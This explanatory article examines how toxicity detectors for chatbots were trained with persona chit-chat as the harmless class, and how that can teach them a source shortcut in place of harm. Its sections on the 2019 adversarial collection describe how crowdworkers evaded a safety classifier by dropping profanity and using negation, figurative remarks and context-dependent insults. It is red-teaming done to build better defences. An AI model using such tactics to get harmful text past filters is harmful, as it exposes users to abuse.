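# Chit-chat as the harmless class in toxicity detection: does the detector learn harm, topic or style?

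## Why does a toxicity detector need harmless examples, and where do they come from?

A toxicity detector is a program that estimates how likely a piece of text is to be harmful. Websites use detectors to pick out comments for human moderators, and chatbot builders use them to check users' messages and the bot's replies before it sends them. Projects differ over what counts as harmful. *Confronting Abusive Language Online* (Kiritchenko, Nejadgholi and Fraser, 2020) includes any language that could offend, demean or marginalise someone, from swearing to threats. *Optimus* (2025), which deals with chatbots, counts a reply as toxic if it could harm or distress the user when read together with the last few turns.

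Some detectors work from lists of banned words, but most learn from examples. People sort a collection of texts into a harmful class and a harmless class (papers also call them offensive and safe, or toxic and normal), and a learning algorithm searches for a rule that separates the two. The harmless class gets less attention but matters as much, because the algorithm can only learn how the two classes differ. In research on chatbot safety, the harmless class has often consisted of chit-chat, meaning friendly small talk between paid participants who are getting to know each other. A detector trained this way might pass its tests by recognising small talk, without learning much about harm.

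### Scores, thresholds and errors

A good example comes from Wikipedia, where editors discuss articles on public talk pages and some of the discussions turn nasty. In *Ex Machina*, Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon (2016) had at least ten crowdworkers judge whether each of 115,737 comments contained a personal attack. Their program split every comment into short runs of letters and learned which runs went with attacks. These runs probably cope better than whole words with creative spellings of swear words. The program gives any new comment a score between 0 and 1.

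Learning here means shrinking a penalty. If the program gives an attack the score s, the penalty is −log s, which is zero when s is 1 and grows without limit as s approaches 0. For a harmless comment the penalty is −log(1 − s), which works the other way round. The program adjusts its internal weights to make the total over all the training examples as small as it can. Take away the harmless comments and only the penalty for attacks remains, and then there is a perfect solution that requires no knowledge of anything: score every text 1. "Good morning" would count as an attack. Harmless examples are what make a high score cost something. (Wulczyn and colleagues got their best results with a refinement. They used as the label the share of workers who saw an attack, so a score of 0.7 means that about seven people in ten would see one.)

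To turn a detector's score into a decision, someone has to pick a threshold and flag everything above it. Perspective API, a widely used commercial detector from Jigsaw, returns a probability and leaves the choice of threshold to its users, as Kiritchenko and colleagues note. Lowering the threshold catches more harmful text but also raises more false alarms, where harmless text is flagged. Xu, Ju and colleagues (2020), in *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots*, explain how false alarms and misses affect a chatbot. In one of their designs, the bot changes the subject whenever the detector flags something ("Hey do you want to talk about something else?"), so frequent false alarms spoil the conversation, while every miss lets toxic language in.

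Wulczyn and colleagues settled on a threshold of 0.425. Attacks make up about 0.9% of ordinary Wikipedia comments, and from the error rates they report one can work out roughly what happens to 10,000 of them:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | 57 | 33 | 90 |
| Not an attack | 34 | 9,876 | 9,910 |

Precision, the share of flagged comments that really are attacks, is 57 of 91, or 0.63. Recall, the share of attacks that the detector flags, is 57 of 90, also 0.63. They match because Wulczyn and colleagues chose the threshold to balance them. Harmful-class F1 is their harmonic mean, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is also 0.63. The harmonic mean is low if either precision or recall is low. A detector that flagged all 10,000 comments would have perfect recall and a precision of 0.009. Their ordinary average is about 0.50, but the F1 is about 0.02.

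Accuracy, the share of decisions that are right, is nearly useless here because a program that never flags anything scores 99.1%, almost as high as the 99.3% of the detector in the table.

Weighted F1, which averages the F1 of both classes in proportion to their size, hides the problem similarly. In *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*, Dinan, Humeau and colleagues (2019) trained a simple word-averaging model on Wikipedia comments. On the same test, it got a weighted F1 of 94.8% and a harmful-class F1 of 71.4%. They prefer the harmful-class figure because the goal is to catch harmful text.

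Harmful-class F1 also has a weakness, however, because it depends on how much harmless text the tester includes. Suppose the Wikipedia detector kept its error rates (catching 63% of attacks and wrongly flagging 0.34% of everything else) on a test set in which 36.7% of the texts were abusive. Its precision would rise from 0.63 to 0.99 and its F1 from 0.63 to 0.77. Vidgen and Derczynski (2020), in *Directions in abusive language training data, a systematic review*, found that 36.7% was the average share of abuse across 63 public training datasets. They put the share in ordinary online talk at probably less than 1%.

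### Four ways to get a harmless class

A random sample of real-life text would be nearly all benign, so people who build training sets search for abuse, which makes it far more common in the sets than in real life. How they collect the harmless text determines what else, besides harm, separates the two classes.

The simplest method is to label a single stream of text and take both classes from it. The comments in *Ex Machina* all come from one website, concern similar matters and went through the same labelling process, so ideally the two classes differ only in whether a comment contains an attack. In practice they also differ somewhat in who wrote them. Random comments contained so few attacks that Wulczyn and colleagues added 78,126 comments by users whom Wikipedia had blocked for personal attacks, taken from around the time of each block, and 16.9% of those were attacks. By their counts,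 more than 97% of the attacks in the pooled data come from the blocked users, compared with about 64% of the harmless comments.

Many dataset builders search a stream for posts that contain suspect words, which skews the sample further. Kiritchenko and colleagues cite evidence that the choice of search terms can bias the trained detector towards particular topics. A dataset can also rely on too few authors. Vidgen and Derczynski report that a single account wrote 99% of the racist tweets in one much-cited Twitter dataset.

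Harmless examples match harmful ones more closely when both come from the same conversations. Xu and colleagues asked crowdworkers to goad a bot into saying something offensive and mark each of its replies as safe or unsafe, then had three other workers verify the labels. Their dataset, Bot-Adversarial Dialogue, has 42,049 safe and 27,225 offensive turns for training. Both classes share the same subjects, occasions and participants, and many of the harmless turns come from a person trying to cause trouble. However, the classes also differ in who tends to be speaking. Bots produced only about a third of the offensive turns, and since person and bot alternated, roughly three fifths of the harmless turns should be the bot's. A detector could therefore partly separate the classes by identifying the speaker. *Just Say No* (2021) applies the same idea to 2,000 Reddit conversations, adding replies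 from two dialogue models and having crowdworkers label the turns.

One can also make a harmless text by changing a harmful one just enough to flip its label. In an invented example, "people like you should never be allowed to vote" becomes "people like you should always be encouraged to vote". The edit removes the harm but keeps the topic, the length and most of the words. In principle, this isolates harm better than any other method. Vidgen and Derczynski think such edits can help reveal a model's limitations. They also class them as synthetic data, which need not resemble the abuse people actually write, and only four of the 63 datasets they reviewed were synthetic.

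The remaining option is to import the harmless class from another source. Some collections make this necessary, since in four of the 63 every text is abusive. A project that asks workers to write offensive messages also ends up with only one class. Dinan, Humeau and colleagues ran such a project and took their harmless class from ConvAI2, a collection of chit-chat. An imported class may share a language and a rough format with the offensive one, but nothing guarantees any further similarity. Different people wrote the two classes, under different instructions, for different purposes and usually about different things. Later projects can reuse the combined data, so a choice like this can spread. *Towards Agile Text Classifiers for Everyone* (2023) used both the 2019 data and Bot-Adversarial Dialogue in its dialogue safety experiments.

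### Persona-Chat and ConvAI2

ConvAI2 repackages Persona-Chat, a dataset that Zhang, Dinan and colleagues built in *Personalizing Dialogue Agents* (2018) to make chatbots less dull and more consistent. They recruited workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Some workers invented 1,155 characters, describing each in at least five sentences of no more than 15 words. The one example they saw began "I am a vegetarian. I like swimming." The researchers then paired workers at random, gave each a character to play, and told them to talk naturally and "try to get to know each other". Early participants talked about themselves too much, so the researchers added a request to ask questions as well as answer them. Messages were also limited to 15 words. Software rejected lines copied from the character description, and workers earned a bonus for good conversations.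 Persona-Chat contains 162,064 messages in 10,907 dialogues.

In the paper's sample dialogue, one character is an artist with four children and a new cat, and the other likes skiing and Cheetos. The skier asks, "How old are your children?" and the artist asks, "Do you watch Game of Thrones?" The characters' descriptions are not entirely cheerful (the skier's includes "My wife does not like me anymore"), but neither speaker stays on a subject for long. *TransferTransfo* (2019) notes the dataset's "rapid turns of topics".

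*The Second Conversational Intelligence Challenge (ConvAI2)* (Dinan, Logacheva and colleagues, 2019) describes a chatbot competition at the NeurIPS 2018 machine learning conference that was based on the Persona-Chat data. The organisers added a hidden test set of 1,015 new dialogues. They list 17,878 training dialogues, exactly twice as many as in Persona-Chat's training set, apparently because they count each conversation once from each speaker's side.

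ConvAI2 was a sensible choice for builders of safety datasets. A detector meant for chatbots should have conversation among its harmless examples, and a dispute on a Wikipedia talk page is not much like a chat between two strangers. ConvAI2 was also public, and someone else had already paid people to write its conversations.

Above all, the chit-chat is clean. *Recipes for building an open-domain chatbot* (2020) reports that the workers were explicitly told not to use toxic language, and its measurements suggest that they mostly complied. A list of unsafe words caught 0.32% of the human lines in ConvAI2, against 12.9% on Reddit. A trained classifier flagged 3.8% in ConvAI2 and 18.5% on Reddit. The classifier's figures are somewhat less trustworthy than the word list's, because the classifier came out of the 2019 dialogue safety project and had probably been trained with ConvAI2 lines as its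 harmless class.

Pay and instructions seem to explain much of the politeness. When the competition organisers let unpaid volunteers chat with the finished bots, so many of the conversations were senseless, offensive or off-task that Dinan and colleagues discounted the results altogether. But people may just be ruder to machines. Xu and colleagues cite a study that found almost 30 times as much profanity when people talked to a chatbot as when they talked to another person. Either way, ConvAI2 records how people behave when asked to be nice to a stranger. Researchers have kept using it in work on toxicity. *Toxic Subword Pruning for Dialogue Response Generation on Large Language Models* (2024) ran its experiments on Persona-Chat and called it the best-known dialogue dataset of its kind.

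Chit-chat's uniformity makes it attractive as a harmless class, but also risky when it is imported from another dataset, because the detector can learn a shortcut. A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but isn't what the label means, so it fails on other data. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, describe an image classifier that recognises cows by the grass they stand on. They also describe a pneumonia detector that had learned to identify which hospital an X-ray came from, for instance by a metal token visible on the scan, and predicted the diagnosis largely from how common pneumonia was there. The text equivalent of that token is a source cue, which is any trace of topic or style that reveals which dataset an example came from, such as a mention of a pet or a cheerful question of fewer than 15 words.

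## How was persona chit-chat made into the safe class?

ConvAI2 became a harmless class almost as an afterthought, in a project about people who attack detectors. In August 2019 Dinan and colleagues, a team of four based mostly at Facebook AI Research, published *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*. They were concerned about trolls who reword insults to get past a filter, and about the users who had fed Microsoft's chatbot Tay so much abuse that its developers shut it down. A detector can do well on ordinary comments and still fail against them. The team planned to pay people to attack a detector, retrain it on the attacks that worked, and then let them attack it again.

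The name comes from secure programming, where some people write software and others look for security flaws in it. Language researchers had already tried a version with two teams, builders and breakers. Dinan and colleagues replaced the breakers with crowdworkers and added the repair step.

### The loop

They trained the first detector, A0, on a version of the Wikipedia talk-page comments that sorts toxicity into six types, such as threats and obscenity. They merged the six types into one offensive class, which made up about a tenth of the 114,656 training comments. The detector was BERT, a neural network already trained on a large body of English text, with one extra layer to classify comments as safe or offensive. Its F1 for the offensive class was 83.3 on held-out Wikipedia comments.

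Workers then tried to break the detector by writing a message that they believed was not OK but that the detector would mark as OK. OK meant "ok to send in a friendly conversation with someone you just met online". Dinan and colleagues chose this wording to cover many kinds of unacceptable content without imposing their own definition, and they meant the last few words to suggest a public forum. Workers could earn up to five points in a sitting, which didn't affect their pay. They had two tries at each point and saw the detector's verdict after every try.

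After collecting 1,000 successful attacks, the team trained a new detector, A1, on the Wikipedia comments plus the training portion of the attacks. In the second round a message counted only if it fooled both A0 and A1, and in the third it had to fool A0 and A2. The team then used the third round's data to train A3. Workers found the job harder each round, and their average score fell from 4.56 points out of 5 to 2.56 and then 1.6. In the first round 74.3% of their messages succeeded, compared with 18.3% in the third.

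More data alone might have caused any improvement, so the team also ran a control. In this "standard" collection, workers wrote messages they considered offensive, with no detector to beat. They wrote 3,000 messages, as many as in the three adversarial rounds combined, and the team split them into three "rounds" of 1,000. The models trained on them are S1, S2 and S3.

### Nine harmless lines for every offensive one

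All 6,000 messages were offensive, so Dinan and colleagues took harmless examples from ConvAI2. Two crowdworkers independently labelled each line safe, using the same standard of what one could send to a new acquaintance. That standard nearly describes ConvAI2 itself, which consists of friendly online conversations between strangers.

They used nine harmless lines for each offensive message, to imitate the balance of the Wikipedia data. The standard and adversarial datasets have the same sizes:

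| | Training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless (ConvAI2) | 21,600 | 2,700 | 2,700 |
| Offensive (written for the project) | 2,400 | 300 | 300 |
| Total | 24,000 | 3,000 | 3,000 |

The double review protects against wrong labels, because two people had a chance to spot any insult in ConvAI2. But it doesn't make the harmless lines resemble the offensive ones in any other respect. The test sets have the same composition as the training sets, so a model that learned to tell ConvAI2 from everything else would get credit for that in testing too.

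Each model also trained on the Wikipedia data, which contains roughly 103,000 harmless comments, some presumably blunt or argumentative. The team tuned the weight given to each source. In the sample training command on Dinan and colleagues' project page, Wikipedia gets 0.6 and the adversarial and standard sets get 0.2 each. The training data therefore included harmless text that wasn't small talk, but this text came from discussions about editing an encyclopedia. All the harmless examples among the short, chatty messages came from ConvAI2.

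Half the time, workers in the adversarial collection received a topic for their message, drawn from a list of 1,365 that other crowdworkers had suggested for general conversation, such as commuting, Gouda cheese, bowling and Arnold Schwarzenegger. The purpose was variety, but the list also brought the two classes closer together, because some of the offensive messages were about the sort of thing people discuss in ConvAI2. A detector therefore couldn't safely treat every mention of such a topic as a sign that a message was harmless. Workers chose their own subject the other half of the time. Dinan and colleagues mention the list only for the adversarial messages, so the standard ones may have been written without it.

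A detector probably couldn't have learned much from message length either. The offensive messages in both collections average 9 or 10 tokens (roughly, words and punctuation marks), and Persona-Chat capped its messages at 15 words.

### What people write when a detector is watching

Attackers mostly gave up swearing. The team counted how many offensive messages contained a word from a public list of obscenities, and how many contained "not":

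| Offensive messages | With profanity | With "not" | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 18.2% | 2.8% | 9.4 |
| Adversarial, round 1 | 2.6% | 5.8% | 10.3 |
| Adversarial, round 2 | 1.5% | 5.5% | 9.0 |
| Adversarial, round 3 | 1.2% | 9.8% | 9.3 |
| Adversarial, within a conversation | 1.6% | 4.9% | 7.8 |

Negation helps attackers because a detector that reacts to individual words can miss how "not" changes their meaning. But nine in ten third-round messages didn't contain "not", so negation can't have been the main trick.

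Dinan and colleagues had people annotate 100 standard messages and 100 from the first adversarial round without knowing which were which. Figurative language, such as a remark about "snakes hiding in the grass", appeared in 19 of the adversarial messages and 11 of the standard ones. Fourteen adversarial messages and eight standard ones required knowledge of the world, such as knowing that many cultures find eating cats offensive. Annotators classed 60 of the standard messages as bullying but only 28 of the adversarial ones. They found 16 standard messages and 25 adversarial ones about a protected group, such as a religion or an ethnicity.

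These samples are small, but they point in the same direction as the profanity counts. A person who only has to be offensive tends to insult someone. If the detector catches the insult, they try something less direct.

### The scores

Each model took the Wikipedia test, the standard test and the three rounds of the adversarial test. The figures are harmful-class F1, with the best in each column in bold:

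| Model | Wikipedia | Standard | Adversarial, round 1 | Adversarial, round 2 | Adversarial, round 3 | Adversarial, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A0 | **83.3** | 68.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| S1 | 80.6 | 83.3 | 51.7 | 10.8 | 12.3 | 27.4 |
| S2 | 81.1 | 85.8 | 69.3 | 26.4 | 17.1 | 41.7 |
| S3 | 82.1 | **88.0** | 68.6 | 31.8 | 13.7 | 41.8 |
| A1 | 81.3 | 83.0 | 71.8 | 0.0 | 32.1 | 40.6 |
| A2 | 78.9 | 85.3 | **79.0** | **64.4** | 0.0 | 55.5 |
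| A3 | 78.0 | 83.7 | 78.2 | 62.1 | **59.9** | **67.6** |

The zeros follow from how the team collected the data. A message entered the second round only if A0 and A1 had both marked it safe. When those models were later run on the round's test messages, they marked them safe again, which gives a recall of zero and an F1 of zero. A0 scores zero on every round, and A2 on the third, for the same reason. A1 scores 32.1 on the third round because nobody was trying to fool it by then. The zeros also lower the combined scores of A1 and A2, which makes the rise from 40.6 to 67.6 look steeper.

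The fairest comparison is between S3 and A3, since they had the same amount of new data and neither served as a target in these rounds. S3 scores 88.0 on the standard test and 41.8 on the adversarial one, while A3 scores 83.7 and 67.6. Training on attacks helped a lot against attacks but lowered scores slightly elsewhere, including by about four points on Wikipedia compared with S3. However, the attacks in the adversarial test were aimed at A3's predecessors, and the team never ran a fourth single-turn round to see how quickly people could learn to beat A3 itself.

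An appendix gives precision and recall, from which one can work back to the number of messages behind each score:

| Model | Standard offences caught (of 300) | Adversarial offences caught (of 300) | Harmless lines flagged (of 2,700) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A0 | 174 | 0 | 37 |
| S3 | 256 | 86 | 26 |
| A3 | 275 | 195 | 82 |

The table has one column for false alarms because each of the seven models raised the same number on both tests. The two tests therefore almost certainly used the same 2,700 ConvAI2 lines. Only the offensive examples got harder, so the drop from 88.0 to 41.8 is entirely due to missed offences.

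A3 also flagged three times as many harmless lines as S3, so some of its advantage against attackers may come from flagging more readily in general. Its performance on Wikipedia is consistent with this, with higher recall than S3 (86.1% against 82.0%) but lower precision (71.4% against 82.2%). Even so, A3's 82 false alarms in 2,700 lines are a rate of only 3%, and a slightly lower threshold would hardly explain the jump from 86 to 195 attacks caught.

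The scores for individual rounds also need some caution, because each round has only 100 offensive test messages. On the third round, S1 caught seven and S3 caught eight, so the difference between their scores of 12.3 and 13.7 reflects only one message and a couple of false alarms.

### Attacks inside a conversation

Much offensive language depends on what came before. "Yes, you should definitely do it!" is harmless unless it answers "Should I hurt myself?" For their last collection, Dinan and colleagues showed workers part of a ConvAI2 conversation and asked them to continue it with something offensive that A0 and A3 would both classify as safe. In one conversation, a speaker who likes to cook asks whether the other person does too. The other person replies that they do on occasion, but love to read more. The worker continues with "reading the menu doesnt count". In another, one speaker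 regrets almost having played for the NBA and the other mentions working at a gas station. The worker has the first speaker answer, "i need to follow my dream to not work in a gas station".

Workers found this easier than the last single-turn round, averaging 2.89 points out of 5 compared with 1.6, even though they faced a stronger detector. The appendix also states that 76.8% of their messages fooled both models, which doesn't fit with 2.89 out of 5 unless workers often left conversations unanswered, so the exact success rate is unclear. Their messages were shorter than before, presumably because the conversation supplied some of the meaning.

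The team collected 3,000 of these replies and again added nine harmless examples for each, this time real ConvAI2 replies together with the conversations before them. Two crowdworkers had reviewed each of these harmless examples as well. The two classes match much more closely than in the single-turn data, because the opening of the conversation comes from ConvAI2 in both and so doesn't indicate the class. A worker who continues a chat about cooking will also tend to stay near that subject. But the final line, which the detector has to judge, still comes from a different source in each class.

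To find out how much the conversation helps, the team trained each kind of model with and without it. One was fastText, the word-averaging model from the Wikipedia experiment. Another was BERT with the conversation and the reply run together. The third, BERT with dialogue segments, adds a marker to every word to show whether it belongs to the earlier conversation or to the reply. All of them also trained on the Wikipedia, standard and adversarial data. The scores are averages over five training runs, give or take one standard deviation:

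| Model | F1 without the conversation | F1 with the conversation |
|---|---|---|
| fastText | 37.1 ± 2.6 | 23.6 ± 1.9 |
| BERT | 56.8 ± 1.6 | 60.5 ± 1.3 |
| BERT with dialogue segments | 59.0 ± 2.5 | 66.4 ± 2.2 |

FastText gets worse with more information because it averages all the words together, and the few that matter disappear among several lines of pleasantries. Its 23.6 is not far above the 18.2 that a program would get by flagging every message. (Weighted F1 hides this almost completely: fastText gets 85.9 with the conversation, and a program that never flags anything would get 85.3.)

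BERT uses the conversation, and uses it more when segments mark where the reply begins. The gain of 7.4 points with segments is about three standard deviations of a single run, so it is unlikely to be noise. But BERT also reached an F1 of 59.0 without seeing any of the conversation, on replies that supposedly needed it. This suggests that context isn't always needed, although Dinan and colleagues conclude that it is critical to a robust detector. Many of the replies may have been rude enough by themselves, or they may just not have sounded like ConvAI2, and we can't tell which from F1.

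### How the data spread

The team released everything, including trained detectors, through ParlAI, Facebook's software for dialogue research. In examples on the project page, the single-turn detector labels "hi how are you?" as OK with probability 0.9996 and "i hate you" as not OK with probability 0.9995.

Two of the four authors, Emily Dinan and Jason Weston, later worked on the 2020 bot-adversarial project, in which Xu and colleagues trained new safety detectors partly on the standard and adversarial sets. The detector they recommended learned from both sets and from conversations in which people goaded chatbots, and the training command on the project page gives each old set the same weight as the new conversations. ConvAI2 lines were therefore still used as harmless examples even after a better-matched harmless class existed.

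The conference version of that work, *Bot-Adversarial Dialogue for Safe Conversational Agents* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2021), also used the 2019 data as a test. A detector pretrained on Reddit and then trained on the same three sources as before (Wikipedia, standard and adversarial) scored 95.1 on the standard test and 85.9 on the adversarial one, but only 60.7 on the new conversations with bots. Adding those conversations to the training data raised that score to 80.8 and lowered the other two slightly, to 93.6 and 83.9. Xu and colleagues attribute the improvement to this detector being the only one trained on data resembling the new test.

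By then the data had become a standard resource. *InstructDial* (2022), a project to teach dialogue models to follow instructions, included it among its toxicity tasks. *Gradient-Based Automated Iterative Recovery for Parameter-Efficient Tuning* (2023) used the single-turn sets to study mislabelled training data by corrupting 30% of the examples and trying to recover from the damage.

The most striking scores came from Google in February 2023. *Towards Agile Text Classifiers for Everyone* tested prompt-tuning, in which a large language model stays fixed and training adjusts only a short string of artificial "words" placed in front of each input. With PaLM 62B, a language model with 62 billion parameters, a few dozen examples were enough to match or overtake the 2019 detectors, which had needed tens of thousands:

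| Detector | Standard | Adversarial | Within a conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best 2019 detectors | 88.0 | 67.6 | 66.4 |
| PaLM 62B, 80 examples | 87 | 77 | 71 |
| PaLM 62B, 2,000 examples | 95 | 91 | 81 |

PaLM scored 89 on the standard test without training, using at most a dozen examples in its prompt. With 80 examples, T5 XXL, a smaller model, scored only 18, 18 and 19, about the same as flagging everything. With 2,000, it reached 90 and 91 on the single-turn tests but only 48 on the conversations. By 2023, the single-turn tests had little room left to distinguish good detectors from very good ones.

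As the data spread, its origins became harder to see. The Google researchers call the three sets "ParlAI Single Standard", "ParlAI Single Adversarial" and "ParlAI Multi", after the software. They describe how crowdworkers wrote the offensive sentences, but not where the harmless ones came from. Xu and colleagues describe the two single-turn sets as 8,000 and 16,000 offensive examples, but the 2019 project collected only 3,000 for each. Their figures add up to 24,000, the size of one complete training set, so they may have counted ConvAI2 lines as offensive by mistake. Someone relying on these descriptions could easily miss that nine tenths of the data was small talk from another project.

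The 2019 conversation data was still in use in 2025. *Overview of Dialog System Evaluation Track* (Mendonça, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition at DSTC12, the twelfth in a series of challenges for dialogue researchers, in which teams had to detect unsafe chatbot replies in several languages. The organisers supplied the 2019 data for training and development, along with the bot-adversarial conversations and a third dataset. They had a language model translate all of it, including the persona chit-chat that serves as a harmless class, into seven languages, among them Arabic and Japanese. DSTC12's *Task2* collection on the dataset-sharing site Hugging Face lists 240,000 rows for the 2019 part, which matches 30,000 examples in each of eight languages, including English.

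This time the organisers used newer material for the final tests, so the chit-chat played no part in them. The winning team, which seems to have fine-tuned language models on the development data, scored 0.965 on the multilingual test, against 0.810 for Llama Guard, a ready-made safety model from Meta. (The measure is ROC-AUC, the chance that a detector ranks a random unsafe reply above a random safe one, so guessing gets 0.5.) On a separate test of culturally specific harms, the same team got 0.483 and Llama Guard 0.513, both about the same as guessing. The 2019 data made up only about a ninth of the training examples, so it explains little of either result. Mendonça and colleagues have left the competition open as a public benchmark, so new projects can easily use the translated chit-chat, although there is no clear sign of a major one using it in 2026.

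## How can a detector score well without recognising harm?

A learning algorithm receives texts and labels, but not the reasons for the labels. If something besides harm also separates the two classes, a rule based on that will fit the data too. Let Y be the label, H the harm in a text, and S the source cue, which here is whether the text looks like persona chit-chat. In the single-turn sets from 2019, most examples fall into two of four possible groups:

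| | Looks like chit-chat | Doesn't look like chit-chat |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless | Nearly all the harmless examples | Very few |
| Harmful | Some, since attackers often got everyday topics | Most of the harmful examples |

Whether a message looks like chit-chat (S) therefore predicts its label (Y) almost as well as whether it is harmful (H). The algorithm could learn which of the two the label represents only from harmless messages that don't look like chit-chat and harmful ones that do.

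### When does a cue cause errors?

Under the formal condition in *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026), an attribute A with value a is spuriously correlated with a label y if knowing that A = a changes the probability of y in the training data, that is, if P(Y = y | A = a) ≠ P(Y = y). One message in ten in the single-turn sets is offensive, so P(Y = harmful) is 0.1. The probability is close to 0 among messages that look like chit-chat and close to 1 among the rest.

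Taken literally, the condition is too broad, because harm itself meets it. Someone has to judge separately whether the attribute is part of what the label means. Ravuru and Srivastava had this problem with reviews labelled positive or negative, where the strongest "spurious" features were the words people use to praise or criticise.

A correlation in the data doesn't prove that a model uses it. In one experiment, models had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. One word pattern multiplied the odds of a contradiction by ten, but neither of the two models tested relied on it.

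Even a model that relies on a shortcut makes no extra errors while P(Y | S) stays the same. If a website had more chit-chat than the training set, but everything else on it was still offensive, "flag whatever isn't chit-chat" would still work. Errors increase when the two sparse groups in the table, offensive chit-chat and harmless text that isn't chit-chat, become more common.

Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, distinguish two kinds of change. In subpopulation shift, a group that was rare in training matters more in use. For example, a hair-colour classifier trained on very few blond men learns to treat being a man as evidence against being blond. In domain shift, the data come from a new source, such as tissue images from a fourth hospital after training on three. A chatbot's detector could face both, because its users will write harmless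 messages about elections and funerals, and will write them in a different style from the paid strangers who produced the training chit-chat.

### Why training favours the easier cue

An algorithm could use both H and S, but the usual penalty makes it learn little from an example once any cue has classified it correctly. For a harmful message with score s, the penalty of −log s gives the detector's raw output (the number it converts into a score) a push of size 1 − s. At the start of training, when s is about 0.5, the push is 0.5. Once the source cue has raised s to 0.99, the push is 0.01, fifty times weaker, and that is all that remains for learning about harm. According to Li and colleagues, the model then tends to overfit the few examples that the shortcut gets wrong, instead of learning the proper feature from them.

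A toy example shows how lopsided the result can be. Suppose a detector uses two signals, source and harm, both positive for the offensive training messages and negative for the harmless ones. The source signal is +3 or −3 and the harm signal is +1 or −1, because many words in a message may hint at its source while a single phrase carries the insult. The detector multiplies each signal by a weight, adds the results to get a raw output z, and converts z into a score, s = 1/(1 + e^−z).

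Both weights start at zero, and every training step raises them in proportion to their signals. The source signal is three times as large as the harm signal, so the source weight is always three times the harm weight. Each weight is multiplied by its signal, so the source contributes nine times as much as the harm, or nine tenths of z. When an offensive training message scores 0.99, z is about 4.60, of which 4.14 comes from the source and 0.46 from the harm.

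If a harmless message doesn't look like chit-chat, this detector's raw output is 4.14 − 0.46 = 3.68 and its score is 0.975. If an offensive message does look like chit-chat, the raw output is −3.68 and the score is 0.025. Both scores are badly wrong, although harm predicted every training label. More training doesn't help, because both weights keep growing in the same ratio.

*Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (2023) analyses a similar case, in which ordinary training leads a model to rely more on the shortcut even though the proper feature completely determines the label. The paper attributes this to the standard penalty, which favours large margins, meaning very confident correct answers. A strong shortcut makes these easy to achieve. In the same setting, models trained towards equal margins on all examples use only the proper feature.

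Neural networks can behave similarly. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) describes a small network trained to separate two curved, interlocking groups of points. When the groups overlapped slightly along the horizontal axis, the network learned a curved boundary that followed their shapes. When they were just far enough apart for a straight line to separate them, the network made almost no use of the vertical axis. Longer training, a different optimiser and several standard remedies for overfitting didn't restore the curved boundary. The paper also proves, for a simplified network with two linked features, that strengthening the dominant feature weakens the network's final response to the other one.

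*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), which introduced the term "gradient starvation", considers a class in which every example has one feature and only some have a second. Neither feature occurs outside the class. The second feature therefore always indicates the class, but the network won't confidently classify an example that has only that feature. Each form of harm is like the second feature. Threats, slurs and snide remarks about someone's job each appear in a fraction of the offensive messages, while most of those messages have in common that they aren't chit-chat.

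It is less clear how much a few counterexamples help. In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) study a network trained on a task where the correct label depends on whether two inputs differ, so neither is informative alone. A third input, the shortcut, matches the label most of the time. They prove that the network learns the shortcut first, and exponentially fast. If counterexamples become rare enough as the number of inputs grows, accuracy tends to 100% on examples that fit the shortcut and to zero on those that don't, even with roughly enough data to learn the real rule without the shortcut present. If the share of counterexamples stays fixed, their preliminary evidence suggests that the network eventually learns the real rule too, but does not forget the shortcut.

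*Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) also proves, in a different simplified setting, that a model learns the shortcut ahead of the proper features early in training. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) argues that computing each training step from a small random batch of examples favours the proper features, whereas using all the examples favours shortcuts. However, LaBonte and Muthukumar's network also trains on random batches, so random batches can't reliably prevent shortcut learning.

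This theory concerns simplified models, and the 2019 detectors had two possible advantages over them. Their training data included harmless Wikipedia comments, although a detector could still have learned one rule for encyclopedia disputes and another for chat. BERT's pretraining may also make it easier to learn to recognise harm.

The evidence on whether prior training protects a model from shortcuts is mixed. Ravuru and Srivastava compared BERT with RoBERTa, a similar model with more prior training. On the sentence-pair task, RoBERTa avoided three shortcuts that BERT used. On CivilComments, a collection of online comments labelled for toxicity, it did no better. They divided those comments into subsets by toxicity and by which of eight demographic groups the comments mention. BERT classified 92.6% of all comments correctly but only 59.0% in its worst subset, and RoBERTa classified 55.7%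 correctly in its worst.

Both models relied on all ten shortcuts that the researchers' software found in the toxicity data, at least when it removed them together. Six involved words for demographic groups, and another was how often a comment used words like "you". The software can only find cues it can write as a yes-or-no rule, so it misses broad differences of topic and style, which matter most with chit-chat.

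### A detector that knows only chit-chat

A hypothetical detector can illustrate how well a pure shortcut could score. It recognises chit-chat but not harm, and it flags 1% of chit-chat and 99% of everything else. Its test set, like the 2019 ones, contains 2,700 chit-chat lines and 300 offensive messages, none of which looks like chit-chat. The detector then screens 10,000 live messages. Again 300 are offensive, but only 30% of the 9,700 harmless ones resemble chit-chat.

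| | Test set | Live messages |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive messages flagged | 297 of 300 | 297 of 300 |
| Harmless chit-chat flagged | 27 of 2,700 | 29 of 2,910 |
| Other harmless messages flagged | (none in the set) | 6,722 of 6,790 |
| Precision | 0.92 | 0.04 |
| Recall | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Harmful-class F1 | 0.95 | 0.08 |

The detector scores very well on the test set, but only about 4% of the live messages it flags are harmful. That is barely better than the 3% it would get by flagging every message.

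Part of the drop in precision comes from offensive messages being rarer in live use (3% instead of 10%), which would lower any detector's precision. But if all 9,700 harmless messages had been chit-chat, the detector would have raised 97 false alarms and its precision would have been 0.75. The rest of the drop, from 0.75 to 0.04, is due to the shortcut.

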